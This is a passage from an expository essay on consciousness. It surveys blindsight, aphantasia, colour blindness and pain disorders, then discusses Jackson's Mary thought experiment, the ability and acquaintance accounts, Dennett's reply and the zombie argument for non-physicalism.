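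| Pain asymbolia | Concern about pain | The sensation of pain, by the patient's own account |

### Blindsight: correct answers from people who deny seeing

Blindsight follows damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes. Patients say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when researchers make them guess about things shown there, they are right more often than chance. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes an early patient, DB, who could point quite accurately at lights he said he had not seen and could tell an X from an O.

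The most studied patient, GY, lost most of the primary visual cortex on one side after a traffic accident at age eight. He said he had lost all his vision to the right, and that as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. In some tests, he could still tell almost 100% of the time which way something on his right was moving. Many scientists conclude that people can use visual information without any experience of it.

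But blindsight also removes much information. Ian Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, notes that patients' sensitivity to contrast is about a hundredth of normal. DB could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, so he probably distinguished X from O by the slant of the lines. GY could tell red from blue 92% of the time when a patch of colour appeared suddenly. When he closed his eyes and opened them only after the patch had appeared, he scored 48%, no better than guessing. He seems to have noticed how strongly a change stood out, without seeing the colour.

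Patients seldom act on what they detect in the blind part of their visual field unless prompted. The psychologist Anthony Marcel remarked in 1986 that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water there. The usual explanation is that the information is unconscious and so cannot give the patient a reason to act. Phillips thinks the example is fanciful, because these patients cannot make out shapes well enough to recognise a glass. He also offers another explanation, that they have a faint experience but are very cautious about reporting it or acting on it.

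His explanation relies on signal detection theory, which separates how strong a signal is from how strong it must be before a person says "yes". Suppose a faint horizontal line produces a response of 4 in the part of the visual system that registers horizontal lines, and 2 in the part that registers vertical ones. If the patient reports seeing something only when a response reaches 8, they will say "no". But if the researcher makes them choose between horizontal and vertical, they can compare 4 with 2 and choose correctly. Someone with such a high threshold will not reach for a glass either, because they do not believe there is one.

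Phillips adds that most patients see well in the other half of their visual field, so they rarely need the blind half. A patient known as TN, who had no working half, walked down a corridor and avoided the obstacles without help, though researchers dispute how to interpret the case.

If patients have faint experiences, they should report more of them when the question changes. GY pressed a button for hardly any of the lights on his blind side when told to press if he saw something, but for many of them when told to press if he was aware of something. He compared moving things to a black shadow on a black background. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, let a patient called GR choose between four levels of clarity instead of only "seen" and "not seen", and concluded that her correct answers reflected weak conscious vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016),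 in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, made a similar comparison with a patient called SL. According to Phillips, when SL had four options instead of two, some of what she had called guesses turned out to be weak experiences.

Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that patients are sometimes aware of something, but object that a vague sense of something being there cannot explain how a patient knows which way it is moving. They also point out that SL performed at chance in four of her five tasks, yet reported awareness more than half the time, so her experiences may have had little to do with her answers.

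Their best evidence comes from an experiment by Navindra Persaud and colleagues in 2011. The researchers showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side, so that he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side but only 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers, so general caution probably doesn't explain why he reported awareness so rarely there. He knew that he usually did well on the blind side, but his high bets there were a poorer guide to which of his answers were right.

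Phillips suggests that experiences on GY's blind side may be so unlike ordinary sight that he applied a different standard to them. Michel and Lau reply that it is hard to see why this would affect his reports but not his willingness to bet. They also note that GY had lived with blindsight for years and taken part in many experiments, yet still could not judge his individual answers well. This seems a good reply, although it relies heavily on evidence from one unusual patient.

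If Phillips is right, blindsight patients are using weak experience, so the condition is no evidence about what people can do without any. If Michel and Lau are right, people can tell things apart without experiencing the difference, but they may be worse at judging whether their answers are correct.

### Aphantasia: solving visual problems without mental pictures

Most people can picture an absent friend's face. People with *aphantasia* have little or no such imagery when they try to visualise something, though they see normally and know what things look like. They therefore lack a kind of experience but still have the facts it usually conveys.

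Psychologists have often used mental rotation as a test of imagery. In a typical task, a person sees two drawings and decides whether they show the same object from different angles. In *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia*, Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024) gave people with aphantasia two rotation tasks, one with block shapes and one with a human figure. The participants with aphantasia took longer than those without it but made fewer mistakes. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* reports that other studies found equal or better accuracy, often with slower responses.

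A patient known as MX shows how someone can get the right answers in a different way. He suddenly lost the ability to picture familiar places or his wife's face, but his visual memory stayed within the normal range. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* reports that in a mental rotation task, ten other people took longer the further apart the angles were, except at 180°, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. MX's times rose up to 40° and then stayed almost flat until 160°. He said he was comparing the angles by eye. He was as accurate as the others, so a test that recorded only right and wrong answers would not have revealed the difference.

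Memory for one's own life is more often affected. People with aphantasia tend to recall past events and imagine future ones in less detail. Adam Zeman (2025), in *Aphantasia and hyperphantasia*, reports that some also have trouble recognising faces. A mental picture could help someone describe a birthday party, since it would hold the positions of the guests and the colour of the cake together. That benefit would come from having a picture-like representation, which leaves open whether the experience of picturing the scene adds anything.

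Some researchers think that people with aphantasia have mental images but don't experience them. In *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight*, Michel, Morales and colleagues consider this view clearly better than the alternatives. Michel's paper *Consciousness Doesn't Do That* (2026), which Vasco Grilo (2026) summarised with Michel's approval, cites experiments in which people briefly remember the angle of a pattern. People with aphantasia do as well as anyone else. Researchers can also work out the angle from activity in the visual cortex of people with aphantasia, and do so more accurately for those who perform better. Michel takes this to suggest that they use an unconscious representation to do the task.

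A brain-imaging study in *Current Biology*, which Eric Dolan (2025) describes in *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia*, found patterned activity in the early visual cortex when people with aphantasia tried to imagine something, though it differed from the activity in other people. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, regard the lack of a shared pattern as a problem for the theory that people with aphantasia have unconscious images, since such images should presumably resemble brain activity during sight. *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?* concludes that if these images exist, they must differ from ordinary ones in content, format or both, and that more data are needed to settle the matter.

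The images might also be conscious but hard to notice. Phillips (2025), in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, argues that many people with aphantasia keep a sense of how things are laid out in space, though it is too schematic to count as vivid on the usual questionnaires. This sense could be enough to rotate a shape in the mind. Bartolomeo and Arcangeli (2026), in *Congenital aphantasia is not imagery blindsight*, note another difference from blindsight. Blindsight patients often feel they are guessing, while people with aphantasia say they just know that spinach is darker than lettuce.

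These accounts differ on what replaces the picture, but in all of them a person can solve the problem without a vivid visual image. Imagery may still be useful to those who have it. MX's slower responses suggest that a picture may be a quicker way to the same answer, and the weaker memories for personal events suggest that other methods do not replace imagery in every task.

### Knut Nordby, a vision scientist who saw no colour

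Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision researcher born in 1942, was a partial counterpart to Mary, the colour scientist in Jackson's thought experiment. He saw only in shades of grey because his eyes had no cones, or too few to make a measurable difference. Cones are the cells that make colour vision possible. In *Vision in a Complete Achromat*, he wrote that he had a thorough knowledge of the physics of colour and of how the eye registers it, but that none of it helped him "understand the true nature of colours".

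He had many practical difficulties. Red berries did not stand out from leaves in bright sunlight, so he felt for them with his fingers. He marked his socks because he could not tell dark blue from black. He knew that the red traffic light is at the top, but in strong sun he often could not see which light was on, so he had to follow other pedestrians.

Nordby found other ways to learn about colours. As a child he memorised the colours of his clothes so that people would stop teasing him. He also learned to guess, for example, that very dark glass was usually cobalt blue. His teacher had printed vowels in red and consonants in black, and the two looked the same to him until one autumn morning, when the classroom lights were on and the vowels looked dark grey. At about 14 he looked at a patterned tablecloth through a red plastic bowl, and the red pattern looked nearly white. He imagined wearing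 strips of coloured plastic on his glasses so that he could name any colour by comparing how light it looked through each strip.

Nordby never made the glasses, but the idea helps explain his difficulties. With suitable filters he could have picked out the red book or matched his socks, even though red would still have looked grey to him. These tasks required information about wavelengths, which his eyes did not provide. Filters would have been slow, because he would have had to inspect berries one strip at a time, whereas a person with colour vision sees the ripe ones stand out all at once. This difference is in the form in which the information arrives, and an instrument that flagged every red object in view would reduce it.

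Nordby's remark about the nature of colours is harder to explain in this way, because he could not have learned what red looks like from a filter. The remark supports the intuition that Mary lacks something in her room. But Nordby did not have her complete physical knowledge, and we cannot tell from his testimony whether he lacked a fact or an ability to imagine and recognise colours.

### Pain that is absent and pain that doesn't matter

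Pain seems more likely than colour experience to affect action, because it makes people stop what they are doing. A few people are born unable to feel it. Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall describe one in *The Challenge of Pain* (1982), a Canadian student called Miss C. As a child, she bit off the tip of her tongue while eating, and was severely burned when she knelt on a hot radiator to look out of a window. She later damaged her joints because no discomfort made her shift her weight or turn over in her sleep. She died at 29 after serious infections.

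An intelligent adult with this condition can know that radiators burn and that joints need rest without knowing that their own knee is burning now. Miss C lacked this information about current harm as well as the feeling of pain, so her injuries alone cannot show that the feeling was necessary.

The surgeon Paul Brand tried to give his patients the information that pain provides without the pain itself. They had lost sensation in their hands and feet through diseases such as leprosy, and injured themselves as a result. In *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), Brand and Philip Yancey describe how his team built pressure sensors that set off a light or a sound when a patient pressed too hard. Patients often ignored the warnings. The team then switched to electric shocks on a part of the body that could still feel, but patients turned the device off when they wanted to finish a job that would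 trigger a shock.

This comes closer to a comparison with matched information, and it suggests that knowing about damage is not enough to stop people from causing it. However, the sensors were crude and the patients had reason to distrust them. Unlike a warning light, ordinary pain also takes over attention, persists, and nobody can switch it off at will. Any of these features could explain why pain prevents damage better, whether or not its felt quality contributes.

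People with *pain asymbolia* typically say that they feel pain but that it does not bother them. In *Asymbolia for Pain* (1988), Marcelo Berthier, Sergio Starkstein and Ramón Leiguarda described six patients who had brain damage but no loss of basic sensation. The patients did not pull away from painful stimuli and showed little or no appropriate emotion. Unlike Miss C, people with asymbolia receive the signal and report the sensation, but they still fail to protect themselves.

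Philosophers disagree about what the patients have lost. Nikola Grahek, in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2001), argues that they feel pain without its unpleasantness. On that view their experience has changed, and the unpleasantness might be what normally moves people to act. Colin Klein, in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015), argues that they have stopped caring about their bodies in the way that makes pain motivate people. The six patients also failed to react to threatening gestures, which cause no pain, and this supports Klein's view. On either account, a person can feel a sensation, recognise it as pain and still not act to protect themselves.

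People who have never felt pain can still judge it in others. Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer (2006), in *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?*, compared people born insensitive to pain with other people. The two groups gave similar ratings to painful situations described in words, and were about equally likely to see pain in faces. But those who had never felt pain gave lower and more varied ratings to videos of injuries in which the victim showed no visible or audible reaction, and they reacted to the videos with less aversion. The more empathetic among them rated the pain higher.

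The pattern resembles that of the blind people who knew that bananas are yellow but did not use colour when comparing fruit. The participants who were insensitive to pain knew how much various injuries hurt when given a verbal description, but this knowledge did not have the same effect on their thoughts and feelings when they watched an injury happen. For most people, the sight of a crushed finger may call up memories of similar injuries. Someone without such memories has to work out the victim's pain from other knowledge.

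Brain scans fit this explanation. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* describes earlier findings that people born insensitive to pain show activity in the insula and the cingulate cortex, two regions that usually respond to other people's pain, along with extra activity towards the front of the brain. They may therefore reach a similar response through more deliberate thought. *Pain suffering and the self* reports that pictures of bodily injury distress these people.

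### Does the experience do the work, or the mechanism behind it?

Several scientific theories give experience a function, and the cases above seem to support them. According to *global workspace theory*, information is conscious when many parts of the mind can use it, including those for speech, long-term memory and planning. If information from GY's blind side affects his guesses without becoming this widely available, that would explain why he denies seeing anything and seldom acts on the information unprompted.

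In *The Search for Invertebrate Consciousness* (2022), Jonathan Birch makes the more cautious suggestion that conscious perception of a stimulus helps with a group of abilities, such as learning to connect two events separated by a gap in time. He does not assume that any of these abilities requires experience. Researchers could look for the whole group in animals and check whether the abilities weaken together when a stimulus is hard to perceive.

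Axel Cleeremans and Catherine Tallon-Baudry focus more on why creatures care about anything. In *Consciousness matters* (2022), they argue that experience gives things value for whoever has it, and so serves as a mental currency for comparing things that have little in common. A tired and hungry walker, for example, has to weigh a meal against a rest. *The value of consciousness* (2025) adds that an experience can be a goal in itself, even when pursuing it makes the creature less likely to survive. This proposal fits the pain cases best. Brand's patients had a signal that stood for damage, but it caused no unpleasantness for them to weigh against finishing the job.

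Michel thinks most experiments on the functions of consciousness have a basic flaw. To make a stimulus unconscious, researchers usually flash it very briefly or hide it behind a distracting pattern. This also weakens the signal, so people may fail at a task because they have too little information, not because the experience is missing. In the comments on Eric Schwitzgebel's *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), Michel compares these experiments to giving people glasses that blur their vision almost to blindness and then concluding that every visual task requires consciousness.

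Learning across a gap in time illustrates the problem. In one common experiment, a tone predicts a puff of air to the eye, and people learn to blink when they hear it. When the tone stops before the puff arrives, learning has seemed to require awareness that the two are connected. But Michel cites evidence that such learning also occurs during sleep and under anaesthesia. He argues that the gap only makes the task harder, so learning requires a stronger signal. That would weaken one of the main examples on Birch's list, though Birch's proposal does not depend on any one ability.

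Michel's solution is to compare conscious and unconscious perception when people can tell the stimuli apart equally well. Persaud's experiment with GY did this, and GY's trouble with betting makes judging one's own accuracy a good candidate for a function that needs experience. Another candidate is the ability to override an automatic response. In a study by Persaud and Alan Cowey, GY had to name a place where a stimulus had *not* appeared. On his blind side he did worse than chance, and he made more mistakes as the stimulus became stronger, so a weak signal cannot explain his errors. He apparently kept naming the place where the stimulus had appeared. Phillips explains this result too, by proposing that GY followed the new rule only when a signal exceeded a very high threshold.

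Schwitzgebel is not convinced that matching performance is always fair. If global workspace theory is true, the ability to tell stimuli apart may be part of being conscious of them. Holding that ability fixed would then be like studying the advantages of height among people whose bones are all the same length. Michel replies that performance and consciousness can diverge far more than bone length and height do, since blindsight patients can perform very well while reporting no awareness. His reply assumes that those reports are accurate, which Phillips disputes.

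Even in a perfectly matched experiment, GY's two conditions would differ in mechanism as well as in experience. When he sees something on his good side, the signals pass through a part of the brain that he has lost on the other side. If he is better at judging his answers on the good side, this might be because he experiences what he sees there, or because the intact mechanism sends more information to the systems that judge accuracy. The same doubt applies to pain. A system that seizes attention and outweighs other goals would have made Miss C move off the radiator, and we can describe such a system without mentioning how pain feels.

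In *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, Michael Herzog and Adrien Doerig object to a recent theory that conscious vision helps creatures to plan and to tell real things from imagined ones. They say that a system could do both without consciousness, which might leave consciousness with no effects of its own.

This objection shows that the evidence is incomplete, but not that experience is useless. Experience might be how human brains do something that a machine does differently, just as wings have a function even though balloons fly without them. Experience might also be the mechanism itself, described from the inside, in which case it would be a mistake to ask which of the two produces the behaviour. Some philosophers argue on other grounds that the felt quality of experience has no effects, but no patient provides evidence for that, because every patient who lacks an experience has also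 lost part of the mechanism. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to test a philosophical zombie, a being with the whole mechanism but without the feeling.

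## What does Mary gain, and could she do anything new with it?

Real people who lack an experience also lack information or part of a mechanism, whereas Mary already knows every physical fact about colour vision when she first sees red. Seeing red still changes her brain, so her story does not isolate felt quality either, but it does hold her knowledge of the physical facts constant. Philosophers have mostly argued about what she gains because the answer bears on physicalism. Their accounts also have practical implications for what Mary could do after her release that she could not do before.

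| Account | What Mary gains | Does she learn a new fact? |
|---|---|---|
| New-fact | Knowledge that no physical description contains | Yes |
| Ability | Abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience | No |
| Acquaintance | Direct awareness of the quality | No |
| Old-fact | A new concept of something she already knew about | No, but she knows an old fact in a new way |

### Fred's tomatoes and the new-fact account

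In 1982, Jackson claimed that Mary learns a fact missing from the physical account. He introduced the idea with Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two heaps that look alike to everyone else. Fred calls the two colours "red1" and "red2" and says they look as different to him as yellow and blue. Jackson argued that scientists could learn everything about Fred's eyes, brain and behaviour and still not know what the extra colour looks like. If surgeons could give other people Fred's optical system, those people would expect to find out.

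Suppose an outsider wants to do what Fred does. She has a meter that shows which wavelengths an object reflects most strongly, and she has worked out where Fred's eyes draw the line. Say the line is at 650 nanometres (an invented figure). One tomato reads 640 and goes on the red1 heap, and another reads 660 and goes on the red2 heap. Fred sorts well in many kinds of light, so she must also correct for the lighting. With enough patience, she can:

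- sort the tomatoes into Fred's two heaps, and do it again after someone shuffles them;
- predict which heap Fred would choose for a tomato he has not seen yet;
- use the words "red1" and "red2" correctly, and notice when other people misuse them;
- find out from Fred's behaviour and brain how different the two colours are to him.

Even with the meter, she cannot:

- tell the tomatoes apart just by looking;
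- remember the two colours or picture them with her eyes closed;
- know what they look like.

Glasses that marked every red2 object would let her sort almost as quickly as Fred, though she would be seeing the marks and not the colours. Her visual system does not support the abilities to remember and picture the colours. Jackson's argument concerns knowing what the colours look like, and it is hard to name a task that requires this knowledge beyond those abilities. He would not accept that this makes the knowledge unimportant. He compares the outsider's view of Fred with H. G. Wells's story "The Country of the Blind", in which a blind community treats a sighted man's vision as only a way to avoid ditches and win fights.

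If Mary does learn a new fact, it is unclear what she could do with it. Jackson's 1982 paper also defends the view that felt qualities have no physical effects, so on his account they would make no difference to anything an observer could detect. Lewis made this an objection in 1988. When Mary says "So that's what red looks like!", physical events in her brain move her lips. If the look of red plays no part in those events, she would have said the same words however red had looked to her, and special information about felt qualities could not affect what anyone does or says. A defender of new facts could reply that felt qualities do affect the brain, but then physics would leave out some of the causes of speech.

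### Abilities instead of information

Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, called the knowledge that experience supposedly gives "phenomenal information", and denied that it exists. For Lewis, getting information means ruling out a way the world might have been. Someone who learns that it is raining in Paris can rule out every possibility in which Paris is dry. If seeing red gave Mary information, some possibilities would have to be physically identical but differ in some other way, and she would learn which of them is real by seeing red. A physicalist like Lewis cannot accept this.

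Lewis therefore adopted the philosopher Laurence Nemirow's proposal that knowing what an experience is like consists of abilities. He describes a machine that has to be shown a pattern before it can recognise it. The machine lacks this ability even when it has the information, because it has no part that would turn a stored description into a template. Lewis suggests that people might be built in much the same way.

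If he is right, Mary's ignorance is partly due to how human brains happen to be built. An engineer could add the missing part to the machine, which could then recognise patterns it had only been given descriptions of. A creature whose brain could turn descriptions of colours into images might likewise learn nothing new on leaving the room.

The ability hypothesis is the clearest of the four accounts about what Mary could newly do. Coleman's *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* illustrates the abilities with Jill, who tastes wasabi for the first time. She can now recall the taste, recognise it when someone sneaks it into her food, and imagine it with the taste of chips to conclude that she would not like them together. Lessons could not have given her these abilities, but lessons cannot teach people to use chopsticks either, and nobody thinks that using chopsticks requires non-physical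 facts.

Critics often object that Mary also gains factual knowledge, such as that *this* is what red looks like. Schwarz replies in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not* that Lewis never denied it. Lewis allowed that Mary may gain new concepts and new thoughts about "this" experience, and denied only that these rule out any possibility that was open to her before.

Another objection is that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue that to know how to imagine red is to know that a particular way of doing it is a way for oneself to imagine red. One must also know this in a practical form, as a swimmer knows a stroke, and not only as a reader of a swimming manual does. If so, Mary's new abilities would involve knowing a fact. Yuri Cath replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Mary could have known the same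 fact in a theoretical form while she was in the room. On her release, she comes to know it in the practical form, which changes what she can do without adding to the facts she knows. Stoljar, in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, also thinks Lewis can answer the objection.

Coleman's own objection is harder to answer. A beginner on a bicycle learns to balance by noticing what toppling feels like and correcting for it. This ability depends on first getting to know a feeling, and Coleman argues that Mary's abilities similarly depend on first knowing how red looks. If so, we still have to ask whether knowing how red looks is knowing a fact, which was the original question. Lewis's machine needs only a template to recognise things, so the ability to recognise things does not always begin with a feeling. But people may acquire such abilities differently, and Coleman seems right that listing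 them does not by itself show that Mary learns no new fact.

### Knowing a shade only while looking at it

People can see far more shades than they can remember. Someone comparing paint samples may see exactly how one red differs from its neighbour, but be unable to picture that red or pick it out an hour later. The philosopher Michael Tye concludes that a person can know what an experience is like without having any of Lewis's abilities. Earl Conee and Torin Alter make a similar point with the example of someone who cannot imagine colours but is staring at something green. People with aphantasia come close to this case. Many cannot picture green, but it would be odd to say that they don't know what it looks like while they are looking at a lawn.

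Conee also argues that being able to imagine a colour is not enough for knowing what it is like to see it. He describes Martha, who has never seen cherry red but is very good at visualising shades that lie between ones she has seen. Once someone tells her that cherry red is midway between burgundy and fire red, she is able to picture it, but Conee says she does not know what it is like to see it until she actually pictures it. This hardly matters in practice, because Martha can picture the shade whenever she needs it.

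Conee thinks Mary gains acquaintance, a third kind of knowledge, separate from knowledge of facts and from abilities. Before her release she may know everything *about* the look of red, including which experiences have it. She then becomes aware of it in the most direct way possible, by having the experience. Similarly, someone who has memorised every fact about Norwich gets to know the city by visiting it. Alter objects that this direct awareness would also let Mary know a fact, namely that an experience has *this* quality.

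Acquaintance alone does not imply that Mary can do much. While she is looking at a red wall, she can compare it with the carpet or notice its colour change towards evening. Once she looks away, she can use what she has learned only if she retains some of it. Cath (2024), in *Knowing what it is like and the three “Rs”*, suggests that people retain such knowledge by retaining the abilities Lewis described, a possibility Conee had also discussed. The acquaintance account may therefore describe what Mary has during the experience, and the ability account what she has afterwards.

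Some of this knowledge may not last. Cath quotes the philosopher Barbara Montero, who remembers that labour pains hurt but says she cannot remember what they felt like. If she is right, she was fully acquainted with the pain but can no longer use that acquaintance to imagine another labour. She can still use the fact that it hurt, which she could also have learned from someone else.

### Learning an old fact in a new way

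The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most physicalists who discuss the argument accept some version of the old-fact account. Brian Loar's is among the best known. On this view, "the look of red" and a description of a certain brain state can refer to the same thing, as two names can refer to the same person. Mary already knew about the brain state. When she sees red, she gains a concept that lets her think about that state as someone who has had the experience does.

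A new way of thinking about an old fact can change what a person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes John, who is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John and believes he is in Venice. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realises that *he* is in Amsterdam, he arguably learns no new fact about where anybody is, but he will stop navigating with a map of Venice.

Mary's new concept could help her in a similar way. When she sees a tomato, she can apply everything she knows about red to it without measuring the light first. But she gains less than John did, because she could already use a meter to connect her facts to a tomato, while he had no way to connect the facts he knew to his own position.

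Lewis doubted that new concepts could explain Mary's progress. Learning Russian also gives people new words for what they already know, but nobody thinks certain facts are available only to Russian speakers. Schwarz notes that the comparison works only if Mary's new concepts can in principle be translated into her old ones, as Russian words can be translated into English. Defenders of the old-fact account deny that they can be. They say no amount of reasoning from a physical description would lead someone to the concept gained by seeing red, even though the description and the concept refer to the same thing. Lewis thought these two claims could not both be true, and whether they can remains one of the main disputes about the argument.

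### Would Mary be surprised at all?

Daniel Dennett rejects the assumption that Mary gains anything. He complains that readers are asked to imagine someone who knows *everything* physical about colour vision, but they imagine someone who knows a lot. In his version, Mary's captors try to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. She says at once that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. She had already worked out how blue and yellow things would affect her nervous system, and what thoughts each would prompt, so she can tell from her own reactions which colour she is seeing.

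The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that many philosophers doubt Mary could identify blue when she first sees it. Others reply that even if she could, she might still learn something. They argue that when she identifies the colour, she forms a new concept of how it looks and connects it with everything she already knew about blue, which gives her beliefs she could not have had in the room.

Dennett's story matters for the practical question even if that reply is right, because Mary would be able to recognise colours by sight the first time she saw them, so one of the abilities on Lewis's list would not require previous experience. But Mary can use her predictions only if she can tell how she is reacting. She may know that blue will produce a certain pattern of activity in her visual cortex, but she cannot observe her own neurons without a scanner, so she would have to rely on reactions she can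 notice, such as feeling calmer or being reminded of something. She might also notice that the blue banana is darker than the ones on her black-and-white television, so a careful captor would match the brightness.

In a 2022 survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner, 82% of respondents disagreed with Dennett, saying that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red. But we cannot tell from the survey whether they imagined her knowing every physical fact, so it does not answer his complaint. Stoljar raises the same doubt more cautiously, suggesting that there may be a kind of physical fact we do not know about, from which Mary could work out how red looks. Nobody has Mary's complete knowledge, so intuitions about what she could deduce are weak evidence either way.

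Mary may also know part of what red is like before she leaves. Lewis never tasted Vegemite, but *Knowing what it's like* (2023) argues that he still had some knowledge of its taste, because such knowledge ranges from approximate to exact. Someone who has eaten ice cream and bubble gum can form a rough idea of bubble-gum ice cream. Mary has seen light and dark greys, so she knows something about how a dark red differs from a pale one, though nothing she has experienced gives her even a rough idea of the hue.

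### Testing the ideal Mary

Chalmers asks directly whether Mary's new experience would improve her performance. An ordinary person in her position might now be able to answer questions about colour that used to be too difficult. But Chalmers doubts that an ideal reasoner, who can draw every conclusion that follows from what she knows, could answer any question she could not already answer in the room. At best, she might answer the old ones faster. A few examples show how far this is plausible:

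| Question | In the room, with instruments | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Is this card red or green? | Measures the light it reflects | Looks, once she knows which colour is which |
| Is orange more like red or like blue? | Works it out from how people judge colours | Compares them by eye |
| Would I enjoy a red bedroom? | Predicts her reaction from facts about her brain | Pictures the room |
| Does the sky look like *this* to other people? | Cannot ask it about a colour she has never seen | Uses what she knows about light and eyesight |

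Experience gives Mary another way to reach the same answers to the first three questions. These questions also show why the test has to allow her instruments. Without a light meter, she could not say what colour a card was, but that would be because she had no information about the card.

There is a more general reason to think that ideal Mary could match anyone's answers. Imagine a colleague who knows the same facts and has also seen colours. If physical events are enough to determine what the colleague says in reply to any question, Mary could work out the reply from the physical facts and give it herself. She could do this even when asked what red looks like, and might say that it is warm and rather like orange. A judge who heard only the words could not tell which scientist had seen red. But Mary would be repeating what someone with the experience would say, so her success would not prove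 that she knew what the colleague knew. The reasoning would fail if felt qualities had physical effects of their own, because the physical facts would then leave out some of the causes of speech.

The question about the sky, which is like the one Marianna faced after seeing the coloured slides, is harder to reconcile with Chalmers's claim. Mary can now wonder whether the sky looks like *this* to other people, and her answer can be wrong. She could not have asked this question until she had seen colours.

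The accounts disagree about whether the answer to Mary's new question is also new. On the old-fact account, an ideal Mary already knew this fact as a statement about light and brains. Lewis would agree that the answer rules out no new possibility, while Jackson in 1982 would have said that she learns something more about other people. Whoever is right, if a researcher asked Mary in her room to point to the slide that matches the sky, she would measure all four slides and choose the blue one. Chalmers accepts that she gains new concepts, so his claim is best read as covering only questions she could already understand in the room.

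The claim covers only questions, and after her release Mary can do some new things that don't involve answering any. She can picture a red door, or dream about one. She can also choose a scarf because she likes the look of it. She might have made the same choice before her release, but only because she predicted she would like the scarf.

Seeing colours would also save an ordinary person time, though it would not for an ideal reasoner who could measure and calculate instantly. An ordinary person in Mary's position would need time to take a reading and work out what it meant. She could pass a written exam on traffic lights, but at a busy junction the light might change before she had finished.

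## Could felt quality do nothing at all?

With suitable instruments, Mary could work out from her room what a colleague who had seen red would say about it, provided that physical events determine the colleague's words. But if they do, the felt quality of red seems to have nothing left to do. Epiphenomenalists accept this, holding that brain events cause felt quality but felt quality causes no physical events. On their view, the felt pain of a burn plays no part in making anyone pull their hand away.

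Few people at first find it believable that felt quality does nothing, and most philosophers who defend the view do so because their other beliefs seem to leave them no choice. They commonly argue from zombies that felt quality is not physical, then add a premise about physical causes that appears to leave felt quality without effects.

### The zombie argument

A zombie has to match a person in every physical respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many physicalists accept that a being could behave and function as people do without having experience, so a being that matched people only in those ways would not challenge their view. *Zapping the Zombies* recounts that the philosopher G. F. Stout described a zombie world in 1931, before the name was in use. Human bodies there would build bridges, write books and argue about materialism, though nobody had ever experienced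 anything.

Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, sets out the argument in four steps:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. Therefore consciousness is not physical.

Something is conceivable in this sense if a person can think it through carefully without finding a contradiction. A married bachelor, for example, is not conceivable. Chalmers thinks the laws of nature probably rule out zombies in our world, but he counts them as "possible" because he thinks the world could have had different laws. For the third step, he borrows an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If God could have created everything physical and left out consciousness, then God had to do more work to add it, so consciousness must be something extra.

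Some physicalists, including Dennett and Lewis, reject the first step. They think anyone who seems to imagine a zombie has overlooked a contradiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, argues in *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008) that failing to notice a contradiction is weak evidence that there isn't one. He compares relying on it to checking that 3, 5 and 7 are prime and concluding that all odd numbers are.

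Other physicalists, such as Loar, accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. Before anyone knew chemistry, people could coherently imagine water without hydrogen, but such water was never possible, because water is H₂O. Likewise, an experience might be a brain process even if nobody can tell this by thinking about the two. Chalmers replies that there is no good independent reason to believe in an identity that nothing explains, and that the main motive for proposing one is to save physicalism.

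Jackson gave a version of the zombie argument in 1982, but thought it a poor way to persuade anyone, because it rests on an intuition that some people sincerely lack. Robert Kirk, who had argued from this intuition, had already begun to doubt it. Partly for this reason, Jackson preferred the Mary argument, since he thought her ignorance was much harder to deny.

### Why zombies alone do not make felt quality inert

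Even if the zombie argument succeeds, its conclusion is only that consciousness is not physical. Gravity once seemed a strange addition to a world of colliding particles, and it moves planets. To show that felt quality is inert, we need further steps:

5. Every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.
6. Nothing non-physical also causes an event that has a sufficient physical cause.
7. Therefore consciousness causes no physical event.

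Philosophers call the fifth step the *causal closure* of the physical. When someone touches a hot stove, heat sets off nerves in the skin, which set off others in the spinal cord and brain, and the muscles contract. If each event is enough to bring about the next, the painfulness of the burn isn't needed to make the muscles contract. The sixth step is needed because an event can have two sufficient causes, as when two stones hit a window at the same moment. It would be very odd if this happened every time someone acted on a pain.

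These are the main positions:

| | Are zombies possible? | Does every physical event have a sufficient physical cause? | Does felt quality affect behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalists | No | Yes | Yes, if it exists, because it is physical |
| Interactionists | Yes | No | Yes |
| Epiphenomenalists | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russellian monists | They disagree | Yes | Yes, as the inner nature of physical things |

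Interactionists, such as Descartes, hold that body and mind affect each other, so they reject causal closure. They can still allow that zombies are possible. A zombie's brain would go through the same events as its human double's, but the events that experience causes in the human would have another cause in the zombie, or none. Koksvik's *In Defence of Interactionism* (2006) argues that there is no credible evidence for causal closure and that interactionism is compatible with well-supported versions of the law of conservation of energy.

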